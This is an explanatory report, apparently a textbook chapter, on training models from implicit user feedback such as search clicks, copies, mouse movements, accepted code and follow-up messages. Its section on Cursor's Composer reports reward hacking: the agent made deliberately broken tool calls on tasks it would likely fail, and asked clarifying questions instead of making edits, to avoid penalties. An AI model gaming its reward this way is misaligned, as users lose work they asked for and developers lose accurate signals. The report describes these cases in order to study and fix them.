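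## Why clicks mislead: what search engines learned

Search engine developers ran short of human judgements long before developers of chat assistants did. Early methods for learning which pages suit which queries relied on experts who labelled pages by hand. Joachims (2002), in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, pointed out that this was expensive and that users rarely gave explicit feedback. But an engine could easily log each query, the ranking it displayed and the links the user clicked. These records, known as clickthrough data, cost almost nothing to collect and require no extra effort from users. Major engines already received millions of queries a day.

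Clicks also come from the person who wrote the query. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) note in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* that experts have to guess what people meant by it. Expert labels are usually not feasible for search within a company or a person's own files. Chang, Gomez and colleagues call clicks an important signal for training search engines, possibly the most important one.

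Suppose the tenant searches for "landlord won't return deposit" and clicks on the third result. Joachims showed that clicks like this one can't be treated as absolute judgements that a page is relevant. He cited data from LASER, a search engine for the web pages of Carnegie Mellon's computer science school. People judged its three ranking methods to be of very different quality, yet the average position of the clicked links was almost the same for all three, at 6.26, 6.18 and 6.04. Users look at only the first few results and click on whatever seems most promising there, even if a much better page is further down.

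Joachims therefore treated clicks as comparisons. If the tenant reads from the top and clicks only on the third result, she probably saw the first two and thought the third looked better. If a user clicks on results 1, 3 and 7, the inferred preferences are 3 over 2, and 7 over 2, 4, 5 and 6. The click on result 1 yields no comparison, because the user skipped nothing to reach it. Reward models and DPO use the same kind of preference pairs today.

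To test the idea, Joachims built Striver, which merged the results of five search engines and learned how to rank them. About 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used Striver, which trained on 260 of their queries. Joachims then blended Striver's ranking with Google's in a single list, so users couldn't tell which engine had supplied a link. They clicked on more of Striver's links for 29 queries and more of Google's for 13. For the other 46, they clicked equally often on both or not at all.

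### Where people look

Joachims's method assumes that people read results from the top, which a log of clicks can't confirm. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tested this assumption with an eye-tracker. They asked 34 undergraduates at Cornell University to answer ten questions with Google, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. Usable recordings from 29 of the students showed that they tended to read downwards. Before clicking the third result, they looked at the second in 82.6 per cent of cases and the first in 73.9 per cent. They looked at the result just below the one they clicked only about half the time.

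A second group of 22 students answered the same questions. Some saw Google's results unchanged, some saw the top two swapped, and some saw the whole page of results in reverse order. None of them suspected any manipulation. Those with reversed results looked further down the page, and the average position of their clicks moved from 2.66 to 4.03. They also clicked less, at 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80. Relevance clearly influenced what people clicked on, since they went further down the page when the worse results were at the top.

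However, position also influenced the students' clicks. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), a fuller report on the same experiments, compares clicks on the top two results with independent judgements of their snippets (the title and short extract shown for each page). The table adds up the normal and swapped conditions and leaves out queries where students clicked on both results or neither.

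| Snippet that judges preferred | Students clicked only the first | Students clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|
| First result | 34 | 2 |
| Second result | 15 | 9 |

When the better snippet was ranked second, most students who clicked on just one of the two still chose the first. They looked at both about equally often, so they hadn't simply overlooked the second. Joachims and colleagues suspect that students trusted Google to put the best result first, and call this trust bias.

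Students also clicked on worse results when the alternatives were worse. Judges ranked the snippets on each results page from best to worst, and the average rank of the clicked ones worsened from 2.10 with results in normal order to 2.45 with the order reversed. Like a Bradley-Terry score, a click can show that a result was better than the alternatives, but not that it was good.

Comparing a clicked result with the skipped results above it was much more reliable. In the first group, 80.8 per cent of the preferences inferred this way matched those of the judges, who agreed with each other in 89.5 per cent of cases. Accuracy did not change significantly when the researchers altered the ranking. But these comparisons can only favour a lower result over a higher one, and Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel warn that a system trained on them tends to reverse its ranking unless developers add other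 constraints.

Comparing a clicked result with the one just below it avoids that problem, but the inferred preferences can then agree with the judges' even if the user made no choice. A user who blindly clicked the first result every time would still produce preferences that agreed with the judges' 62.4 per cent of the time, because Google's ranking was fairly good.

All these figures come from students at one university. Only five students in the reversed condition provided usable eye-tracking data, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size.

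### The examination model

Another approach is to estimate how much position affects clicks and correct for it. The examination model assumes that a user clicks on a result if they see it and it looks relevant:

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{seen} \mid \text{rank}) \times P(\text{looks relevant}).$$

Suppose everyone who searches for help with a deposit sees the first result, and 30 per cent find it relevant. Only 40 per cent see the second, but it would look relevant to 60 per cent of searchers. The first gets $1 \times 0.30 = 0.30$ clicks per search and the second gets $0.40 \times 0.60 = 0.24$. This distortion, called position bias, puts the first result ahead on raw clicks, although the second would suit twice as many people.

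Dividing each click rate by the probability that users see the result recovers the right order, since the first result gets $0.30/1 = 0.30$ and the second gets $0.24/0.40 = 0.60$. Each click on the second result then counts as $1/0.40 = 2.5$ clicks, because for every person who saw it and clicked, another 1.5 would have clicked if they had seen it. Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting. The propensity is the probability that a relevant result gets a click, which in this simple model equals the probability that the user sees it.

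In general, let $c_i$ be 1 if user $i$ clicks on a result and 0 otherwise, let $p_i$ be the probability that the user sees it, and let $r$ be the share of users who would find it relevant. The estimate from $n$ searches is

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c_i}{p_i}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{c_i}{p_i}\right] = \frac{p_i\, r}{p_i} = r.$$

The estimate is therefore right on average, provided that $p_i$ is correct and never zero. Weighting cannot help a page at rank 10,000, because nobody scrolls that far. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel use the same weights to train a ranking function, which learns to move clicked results up and gives more weight to clicks on rarely seen results. The method needs no labels for results without clicks, so it doesn't have to treat them as bad.

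Weighting clicks this way increases the variance of the estimate. Each term in the sum has a variance of $r/p - r^2$. For a page that 60 per cent of users would find relevant, this is 0.24 if everyone sees it, 1.14 if 40 per cent do and 4.64 if 12 per cent do. In the last case, each click counts as 8.3 clicks, and the developer needs about 19 times as many searches for an equally precise estimate. Developers can reduce the variance by setting a minimum propensity, which is called clipping. With a minimum of 0.3, a click counts as at most 3.3 clicks, but the estimate for the page that 12 per cent of users see then averages 0.24 instead of 0.60.

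The developer also has to know how often people see each position. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) points out that an engine records only clicks, with no separate record of whether someone saw a result or found it relevant. A click rate of 0.24 could come from a good page that few people saw or a mediocre page that everyone saw.

Randomization can separate the effect of a result's position from its relevance. For a small share of searches, the engine swaps the first result with a lower one. If the usual first result gets 0.30 clicks per search at the top and 0.12 in second place, the page is the same in both cases, so users see the second position 40 per cent as often as the first. These ratios are enough, because multiplying every propensity (the chance that users see a position) by the same number doesn't change the order of the pages. Some users get a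 slightly worse ranking during the experiment, but shuffling all the results would make rankings far worse.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel tried the method on a search engine for scientific articles. They made random swaps for seven days and found that the propensity fell to about 0.12 at the lowest positions they tested. They trained two ranking functions on 21 days of clicks, one with the correction and one without. When they showed real users a blend of the two rankings, the corrected version won 95 queries and lost 60, with 102 ties. It also beat the engine's existing hand-built ranking by 87 queries to 48.

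In simulations, the uncorrected method hardly improved with more clicks, while the corrected one kept getting better. With little data, though, the uncorrected method did better because its estimates varied less. The correction could still work when the estimated propensities were too high, but estimates that were too low could do harm because they gave a few rare clicks enormous weight.

The model still leaves out trust bias, because it assumes that someone who sees a result is equally likely to click on it in any position. Suppose users who see the top result click on it 90 per cent of the time if it is relevant and 30 per cent if it is not. In second place, the figures are 80 and 5 per cent. A relevant result then loses a ninth of its clicks when it moves down one place, while an irrelevant one loses five sixths, so no single divisor can correct both. *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased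 Learning-to-Rank* (Agarwal, Wang and colleagues, 2019) combines the weights with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a clicked result was relevant. The method significantly outperformed earlier ones on three sets of data from personal search.

### What the correction leaves out

Even with perfect propensities, the model estimates how relevant a result looks before anyone has opened it. The tenant decides whether to click based on a title and two lines of text. A page called "The one letter every landlord fears" may draw more clicks than "Tenancy deposits: how to make a claim", even if only the second explains what to do. This could happen even if both were shown in the same position, so correcting for position would not help.

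The eye-tracking experiments offer some evidence of this. When students clicked on two results for the same query, judges who read only the snippets preferred the later choice 46.9 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Judges who read the pages themselves preferred it 64.3 per cent of the time. This fits the idea that some students clicked on a promising snippet, found a disappointing page and went back for another. But the uncertainty on each figure is about 15 points, so the evidence is weak. Most other ways of inferring preferences agreed with the judges only about 3 points less often for pages than for snippets. So snippets were a decent guide to pages, at least in Google's results at the time, but website owners who compete for clicks have a reason to make them less reliable.

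Dwell time, the time a user spends on a page after clicking, can help an engine interpret clicks. If the tenant returns to the results after four seconds, the page probably didn't match its title, and the engine can discount her click. But studies disagree about how well reading time measures relevance. Joachims and colleagues cite two that found it indicated interest in news stories, and one that found it did not indicate relevance in search because it varied so much between people and tasks. Another study predicted the relevance of individual results well by combining reading time with other behaviour, including how the user left the page.

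A tenant may spend a long time on a page because it is useful, because it is badly written, or because she has stepped away from the screen. She may leave quickly because she found the deadline for her claim in the first line. Dwell time, the time a user spends on a page, also can't correct for the page's position in the search results, since a page that nobody opens has no dwell time. It doesn't show whether the page was right either, so if the tenant spends ten minutes reading outdated advice, the search engine wrongly counts her as satisfied.

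Some satisfied users never click, because a snippet can give them all they need, such as the height of a mountain or the deadline for a claim. Li, Huffman and Tokuda named this "good abandonment" in 2009. A falling click rate is therefore ambiguous. Fewer clicks were a sign of worse results in the reversed condition, but an engine that starts to display answers above its links will also get fewer clicks, and its users may be better off.

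A user's next action can sometimes show why they didn't click. About 40 per cent of the second group's queries received no clicks. When students followed one of these with a new query and clicked a result, judges preferred that result to the earlier query's top result in 85.4 per cent of cases. Rephrasing a query without clicking was thus strong evidence that its top result had been poor. If a user leaves without clicking or searching again, the log doesn't show whether they found the answer or gave up.

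### AdLlama

In advertising, clicks are much closer to what the developer wants. Meta offers Facebook advertisers a tool that rewrites their text with a language model. Advertisers can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions of an ad. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model called AdLlama for this tool, using clicks as the measure of quality.

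Advertisers had long tested several human-written texts for the same ad, keeping the picture, title and target audience the same. Jiang and colleagues paired these texts and labelled the one with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click) as preferred. They trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on the pairs, then tuned the policy using PPO with penalties for KL divergence and length. Like Joachims, they found comparisons more useful than absolute scores, as a reward model trained to predict click-through rate directly was worse at identifying which of two similar texts would do better.

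These data avoid several problems of search data. The two texts belonged to otherwise identical ads, so a better picture couldn't explain the difference. Each text also had thousands of viewers, which reduces the noise in its click rate. Selection may still have distorted the pairs, because Meta's delivery system favours versions that perform well and may have shown the two texts to different kinds of people.

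In the final test, which ran for ten weeks from February to April 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only with SFT on examples of rewritten ads. Because the assignment was random, the test didn't depend on how Meta had collected the training data. Both models started from the same 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7 per cent higher, a rise from about 3.1 to 3.3 per cent. The total number of views did not change, so the higher rate came from more clicks.

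The estimated improvement of 6.7 per cent had a p-value of 0.03, and its standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.7 to 13 per cent. An improvement is therefore likely, but it could be much smaller or larger than the estimate. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more versions of their ads, though not more ads, a sign that they liked its suggestions better.

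This is good evidence that training on clicks can increase clicks. The increase was useful here because the ads were meant to get an immediate response, so a click was at least a step towards what the advertiser was paying for. But clicks were still a substitute. Jiang and colleagues explain that advertisers usually want a purchase or other conversion, but that conversions are too rare to provide a reliable signal. A text that attracts curious people who never buy would still earn a high reward. The experiment also measured success for advertisers rather than for the people who see the ads, who may have no wish to click. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that training for performance could come at the expense of creativity or an advertiser's preferred tone.

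### What doesn't carry over to a chat

A chat assistant usually gives one response, so using it doesn't produce a preference pair. Without a ranking, the developer also can't swap two results to learn how often people see each position. A user's request and its answer may be unique as well, whereas Meta could average over thousands of people who had seen the same text. A developer can still compare how often users take some action with each of two models, but it can't calculate a meaningful click rate for a single response.

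Chat responses often contain nothing to click on. Chang, Gomez and colleagues report that many chat systems have almost no clickthrough data, because users seldom follow the links in a response. When users do follow one, their reason is unclear. The tenant might open a link to the law on deposits because the answer interested her, or because she didn't believe it.

One advantage of chat over search is that users can read the response before they act on it. But this also makes "good abandonment" normal, where users leave without clicking because they have what they needed. A search engine mainly sends people elsewhere, while an assistant tries to put the whole answer on the screen. Unless the developer also records actions such as copying, the log may look the same whether the tenant sent the letter or gave up on it.

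## Inferring quality from what users do in a chat

A chat assistant or coding tool can record what users do after a response appears, but each of these actions can follow a good response or a bad one.

| Action | Why it could follow a good response | Why it could follow a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The tenant pastes the letter into an email | She pastes a doubtful claim into a search engine to check it |
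| Regenerating | She likes the letter and wants a second version to compare | The letter misses the point |
| Editing | She only has to fill in names and dates | She has to take out a false statement |
| Accepting a code suggestion | It is what the programmer was about to type | It looks right but contains a bug |
| Scrolling | She reads to the end because the advice is useful | She is hunting for the one line that answers her question |
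| Leaving | She has what she needs | She has given up |

Copying is probably the clearest of these signals, since people rarely copy text they have no use for. But when a user doesn't copy a response, the log doesn't show why.

### A model of copying

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM for training a reward model on such logs. They assume that a copy happens only if the response is good and the user acts:

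$$c = g \times a.$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the user copies the response, $g$ is 1 if the response is good, and $a$ is 1 if the user is inclined to act on a good response. Under this assumption, every copied response is good. An uncopied response may be bad, or the user may have been content just to read it, so the log contains no confirmed bad responses. The chance that a user acts, called the propensity, also varies between kinds of request. People often copy a factual answer into their notes but rarely copy a conversational reply, however much they like it.

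Suppose factual answers are good 60 per cent of the time, and users copy half of the good ones. Conversational replies are good 80 per cent of the time, but users copy only 5 per cent of the good ones. ImplicitRM divides responses into four groups, which would have these sizes:

| Group | In the log | Factual answers | Conversational replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, and the user acts | Copied | 30% | 4% |
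| Good, but the user doesn't act | Not copied | 30% | 76% |
| Bad, but the user would have copied a good one | Not copied | 20% | 1% |
| Bad, and the user would not have acted anyway | Not copied | 20% | 19% |

An uncopied factual answer therefore has a 30/70, or 43 per cent, chance of being good, and an uncopied conversational reply has a 76/96, or 79 per cent, chance. A naive method that treats every uncopied response as bad would estimate that 30 per cent of factual answers and 4 per cent of conversational replies are good. It would wrongly rank factual answers above conversational replies, and a policy trained on its scores would learn to write text that people tend to copy.

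ImplicitRM trains two estimators. One estimates $q(x)$, the probability that a response is good, and the other estimates $p(x)$, the probability that the user acts. Here $x$ stands for the prompt and response together. Both estimators are small networks that sit on top of a frozen language model. Together they give the probability that an uncopied response is good:

$$w = \frac{q(x)\,\big(1-p(x)\big)}{1-q(x)\,p(x)}.$$

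For a copied response, $w$ is 1. The loss for the quality estimator is the average over all responses of

$$-\,w \log q(x) - (1-w)\log\big(1-q(x)\big).$$

This is the usual loss for a yes-or-no label, except that the label can be a fraction. For example, a conversational reply that the user didn't copy counts as 79 per cent good and 21 per cent bad. The propensity estimator uses the same loss, but replaces $w$ with the probability that the user was inclined to act. Each training step recalculates these probabilities from the current estimates, holds them fixed and then updates both networks. After training, the quality estimator serves as the reward model.

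### How well it worked

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets of rated responses. They used the ratings to label each response good or bad, simulated users who copied some of the good responses, and checked how well each method recovered the labels. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions explain.

| Dataset | Naive method | Best of 14 other methods | ImplicitRM |
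|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM had the highest $R^2$ on all three, but in each case an existing method achieved more than four fifths of ImplicitRM's improvement over the naive method. That improvement was largest when copies were rare. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's $R^2$ was about 0.65 higher than the naive method's when simulated users copied 10 per cent of good responses, and 0.10 higher when they copied 90 per cent.

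The team also used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, where "good" means less harmful, to tune two policies with GRPO. An AI judge rated 92.6 per cent of one policy's responses to requests for harmful content as safe after training with ImplicitRM, compared with 90.6 per cent with the best alternative and 83.8 per cent with the naive method.

### Whether copies can separate quality from propensity

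Wang and colleagues prove that their quality loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss they would compute if they knew which responses were good. The proof assumes that the group probabilities are correct, but those probabilities depend on $q(x)$, which the method is supposed to estimate.

As with clicks in search, the log shows only the product of quality and propensity. A copy rate of 4 per cent could come from a quality of 0.8 and a propensity of 0.05, or from 0.2 for both, and both pairs produce the same training signal. Suppose the true quality of conversational replies is 0.8, but the estimates of quality and propensity have both reached 0.2. An uncopied reply then has a $w$ of 0.16/0.96, or 0.167. Averaged over copied and uncopied replies, the label is $0.04 \times 1 + 0.96 \times 0.167$, or 0.20. This equals the current quality estimate, so training doesn't move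 it towards 0.8.

This difficulty also arises in positive-unlabelled learning, where some good examples are labelled and nothing else is. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of the field, and *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) both call the problem ill-defined without further assumptions.

*Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) shows that the data determine both functions if each is a logistic curve with its own parameters. Even then, according to *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023), one can't tell from the labels which function is quality and which is propensity. ImplicitRM's two networks have the same architecture and mirror-image losses, and they can fit many shapes besides logistic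 curves. If they swapped roles, the network used as the reward model would score responses by how likely people are to copy them.

A developer can solve the problem with outside information. Annotators could judge a random sample of uncopied responses, which would measure quality directly. Or the developer could look at responses that are certainly good, such as calculations that a program has checked. The rate at which users copy those responses is the propensity for that kind of request. The developer can then apply inverse propensity weighting, as in search, and divide the 4 per cent copy rate by 0.05 to get the correct quality of 0.8.

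ImplicitRM did well in the experiments, possibly because the simulated users made the task easier. Wang and colleagues set the probability of acting at 1 for good responses and 0.5 for bad ones, then hid or revealed copies at random to reach a chosen copy rate. As described, this gives every good response the same chance of a copy, whether it is a factual answer or a conversational reply. The test therefore omits the difference in propensity between kinds of request that the method was developed to handle.

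If the propensity is constant, the naive method should underestimate quality by a constant factor but still rank responses correctly. Part of ImplicitRM's higher $R^2$ may therefore come from correcting the scale. The safety results suggest that ImplicitRM also improved the ranking, since GRPO's advantage formula cancels out any constant factor.

The simulated users also behaved unlike real ones. In PKU-SafeRLHF they copied only the less harmful responses, but someone who asks for malware is more likely to copy the malware than a refusal. The "true" preferences in UltraFeedback are GPT-4's scores. Some of the researchers work at the Chinese social-media company Xiaohongshu, but the experiments used no logs of real users. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a copy always indicates a good response, and they leave accidental clicks to future work. The assumption also fails when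 a tenant copies a dubious paragraph to check it.

### Mouse and eye movements

Users move the mouse far more often than they copy text, because most people who read a long response on a computer have to scroll. Chang, Gomez and colleagues tested whether these movements reveal preferences. The 59 paid workers in their dataset, IFLLM, chose topics they wanted to know more about and asked chatbots at least three questions on each. In 695 comparisons, they saw responses from two models side by side and said which they preferred. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and used a webcam to estimate where the worker was looking.

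The team turned these recordings into features, such as how long a worker spent on each response and how far they read. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, used these features to predict which response the worker preferred. It was right 64.2 per cent of the time, compared with 55.5 per cent for a model given only the text and 50 per cent by chance. Workers tended to prefer the response they had read further into.

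The figure of 64.2 per cent is probably too high. To choose the 50 most useful features, the team trained a forest on all the data, including comparisons they later used for testing. This favours features that fit the test data by chance. A forest that used all the features reached 60.7 per cent, which is still about 5 points above the text-only model. But with only 695 comparisons, each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points.

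The value of the mouse data also depends on the layout. Long responses didn't fit in their boxes, so workers had to move the mouse over a response to scroll through it. For short responses, mouse and gaze positions were only weakly correlated. Mouse data might be much less informative for an assistant that shows one response on a page that scrolls as a whole. The forest's predictions of a worker's rating of a single response, from 1 to 5, had an $R^2$ of only about 0.05.

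Chang, Gomez and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to tune eight small base models after SFT, with a variant of DPO that gives more weight to confident predictions. GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' responses from 1 to 10 before and after this tuning.

| Source of the preferences | Average gain over SFT |
|---|---|
| Workers' own choices | 0.11 |
| Model that saw only the text | 0.12 |
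| Forest without mouse data | 0.11 |
| Forest without gaze data | 0.35 |
| Forest with both | 0.19 |

The standard error of each gain is about 0.05. Mouse data nearly tripled the gain from text, but only in the forest without gaze data. The forest with 64.2 per cent accuracy did not clearly beat the text-only model. Chang, Gomez and colleagues suspect that this forest overfitted to noise in the gaze recordings.

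More strangely, training on the workers' actual choices helped no more than training on guesses from the text. Chang, Gomez and colleagues attribute this to a difference in method, since choices don't come with confidence scores and so had to be used with ordinary DPO. The experiment therefore can't show that mouse movements are better than explicit feedback. GPT-4.1 mini's preferences may also differ from the workers'. In a small check with human raters, the forest with both kinds of data did better than the text-only model, but the check covered only 30 prompts and one of the eight models.

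Another practical limitation is that this kind of reward model needs mouse data for every response it scores. Unlike an ordinary reward model, it can't score a policy's new responses until users have read them.

Tracking the mouse also collects information that people haven't chosen to share. The tenant knows when she copies a letter, but may not know that a website recorded her mouse resting for a minute on a paragraph about eviction. Over many conversations, such records could reveal worries she never typed. Chang, Gomez and colleagues obtained the workers' consent, recorded no video and anonymised the workers' IDs, but they warn that their research might encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without consent. Mouse tracking is easier to hide than eye tracking because browsers ask for permission before a website can use the camera, but not before it can follow the mouse across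 its own page.

### Star ratings and search queries at eBay

User behaviour has sometimes been more useful than explicit ratings. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) compared the two at eBay, which translated product titles from English into Spanish and let customers rate the translations from one to five stars. The team had about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and half the titles averaged five stars.

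Three bilingual annotators re-rated 1,000 of the translations, and their average ratings had almost no correlation with the customers' (−0.05). This is partly because the task is hard, as the annotators hardly agreed with each other either. Kreutzer and colleagues also suspect that customers were rating other things, such as the picture, the product or their experience with the purchase.

Training directly on the ratings did not improve the translations. On BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a reference, the system scored 28.4 before training and 28.2 afterwards. It also scored 28.2 when the team assigned the ratings to translations at random.

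Training the system to imitate the rated translations worked much better and raised BLEU to about 34.5. However, it made no significant difference whether the team used all the translations, only those with five stars, or a random selection of the same size. The system benefited from seeing product titles, which it had never trained on before, but gained nothing measurable from the stars.

The behavioural data came from eBay searches. A customer typed a query in Spanish, eBay translated it to find products, and the customer clicked on a translated title. Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded the system for using words from the customer's query in the title, rather than treating the click itself as a measure of quality. For example, one customer searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock), but the title used "cerradura", another word for lock. The reward favours "candado".

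This reward raised the share of query words that appeared in the translated titles to 68.1 per cent, from 63.2 per cent when the system only imitated the same kind of data. BLEU rose only slightly, from 34.4 to 34.5, because imitation alone had already produced the gain from seeing product titles. The team had to keep some imitation in the training, or the system would have learned to write titles containing only query words.

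The queries were informative because customers wrote them before seeing the translation, so a nice picture or a low price couldn't influence the wording. They also showed which word to change, whereas a two-star rating applies to the whole title. Customers had a reason to choose their words carefully, since they were searching for something to buy. Even so, Kreutzer and colleagues kept only 15 per cent of the searches after removing those where the query translation or the search had probably gone wrong.

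### Accepted code

In code completion, the user reacts to almost every suggestion. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts the programmer's next change. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key, or rejects it by carrying on. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company behind Cursor trains the model on these decisions.

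In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If programmers accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model should therefore make a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), so the improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted ones.

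Data from Cursor's Tab avoid the main problems ImplicitRM addresses. The log records rejections as well as acceptances, and programmers have to respond to a suggestion to continue working, so the probability that they give feedback (the propensity) is close to 1. They also know what they were about to write, so they can judge a short suggestion quickly. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor can release a new version and collect data on it within two hours, so the model trains on reactions to its own recent suggestions.

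However, a programmer can accept code that doesn't help. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to solve as many tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, and others had autocomplete or a chat assistant based on models of varying ability. Programmers generally finished tasks faster with models that did better on standard coding tests. But how often they accepted suggestions or copied code from the chat was related to how helpful they found the assistant, not necessarily to how well they did. So Cursor's higher acceptance rate is good evidence that programmers liked the suggestions more, but it doesn't show that they produced working code faster.

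Edits could reveal more than acceptance does. If the tenant deletes an apology from the letter before sending it, her version and the original form a preference pair, and the difference shows what she disliked. But she probably makes that change in her email program, where the assistant's developer can't see it. A code editor can record such changes because users revise the code there.

But rewritten code doesn't necessarily mean the suggestion was bad. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) compared usage data from GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, with programmers' own reports of their productivity. The researchers were surprised to find that reported productivity correlated better with the acceptance rate than with measures of how much accepted code survived. They suggest that a programmer may find a suggestion useful as a starting point even if little of it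 remains. Since productivity was self-reported, the result also fits Mozannar and colleagues' finding that acceptance reflects how helpful a tool seems.

Cursor later extended this training to Composer, an agent that carries out larger programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports an A/B test in which the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28 per cent more often and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. It gives no margins of error for these modest changes.

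The team also describes two cases of reward hacking. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and the team at first discarded examples in which it had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures didn't count against it. The team fixed this by treating broken calls as negative examples. In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the team changed the reward.

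In both cases, the agent did better by avoiding judgement than by risking a bad one. Tab's reward of 0 for showing nothing deliberately creates a similar incentive, because a programmer who is typing often doesn't need a suggestion. But someone who asks an agent to fix a bug does need an answer, so the agent's developer has to decide what a missing judgement means. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to notice with real users than with simulated tasks, because people complain when their work doesn't get done. Cursor also uses artificial tasks, and created 25 times as many for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. In some of these, the agent has to rebuild a deleted feature and the reward comes from software tests, but Cursor reports reward hacking there as well.

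## Learning from what users say next

Cursor counts dissatisfied follow-up messages as evidence against its agent. This treats each message as a thumbs-down, although the user may also have explained what went wrong. If the tenant answers the draft letter with "Less apologetic, please, and the deposit was 900, not 800", the developer can tell which sentences and which number to change. She also has a reason to write this, because she wants a better letter.

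### What counts as feedback

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts such replies into praise and four kinds of negative feedback. A message that fits none of the five, such as a request about something else, doesn't count as feedback.

| Category | What the user does | How the tenant might put it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Praises the response | "Great, that's just what I needed" |
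| Rephrasing | Makes the same request in other words | "I meant a letter to the landlord, not the agent" |
| Make aware without correction | Says that the response is wrong | "That's not right" |
| Make aware with correction | Says what is wrong and how to fix it | "The deposit was 900, not 800" |
| Ask for clarification | Asks for information that the response left out | "Which law is that?" |

The team used a language model to find these replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M and extracted more than 170,000 of them. Estimates of how common they are vary widely. According to Wang, Li and colleagues, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found feedback in about 30 per cent of conversations. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 12.8 per cent of WildChat's multi-turn conversations. Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled 109 conversations by hand and counted more than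 half of users' messages in later turns as feedback. People in long conversations probably stay on one task and use nearly every message to ask for a change to the last response.

Most of this feedback is negative. Shi and colleagues found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. They point out that training on such data gives extra weight to users who tend to complain.

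Extracting feedback is far from reliable. Two members of Liu, Zhang and Choi's team labelled the same conversations and reached a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, and 0.60 on which kind. GPT-4o-mini did much worse. With Don-Yehiya and colleagues' instructions, it found 27 per cent of the feedback, and 76 per cent of the messages it flagged were feedback. New instructions with worked examples raised the first figure to 36 per cent but lowered the second to 61 per cent. The exact scores deserve some caution, because the team reports higher accuracy for sorting messages into three classes than into two, which can't happen if the two classes are made by merging the three.

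GPT-4 did better with the broader labels in *WildFeedback*. Its kappa with human experts was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, similar to the experts' agreement with each other. Dissatisfaction is the more common signal but is harder to recognise.

### Replies that could mean several things

Even a correctly classified follow-up can mislead about the quality of the earlier answer. Suppose the tenant asks how to get her deposit back, reads the answer, and then asks what to write to her landlord. If her second question is classified as rephrasing, it counts against the first answer. That answer may have been vague, or it may have taught her what to ask next. Liu, Zhang and Choi describe a user who asks the assistant to label the y-axis of a plot. They take this to mean that the plot fell short, but the user may not have asked for labels in the first place.

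"Thanks" counts as praise, although people also thank an assistant for trying. A change of topic counts as no feedback, which is sensible because a tenant who asked for help with a letter may have sent it or given up on it.

The most troublesome case is a user who wrongly corrects a right answer. If the letter gives the correct legal deadline and the tenant insists on a different one she heard from a friend, her reply belongs under "make aware with correction", the most detailed kind of feedback. The taxonomy has no category for mistaken users, so even a perfect classifier would pass her reply on for training. Catching the error requires checking the deadline against the law.

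Liu, Zhang and Choi did rule out one other explanation for complaints, that refusals annoyed users. Models refused fewer than 3 per cent of requests in either collection of conversations, and refusals were about as common before complaints as elsewhere.

### Complaints as rejected responses

Shi and colleagues turned complaints into preference pairs for DPO:

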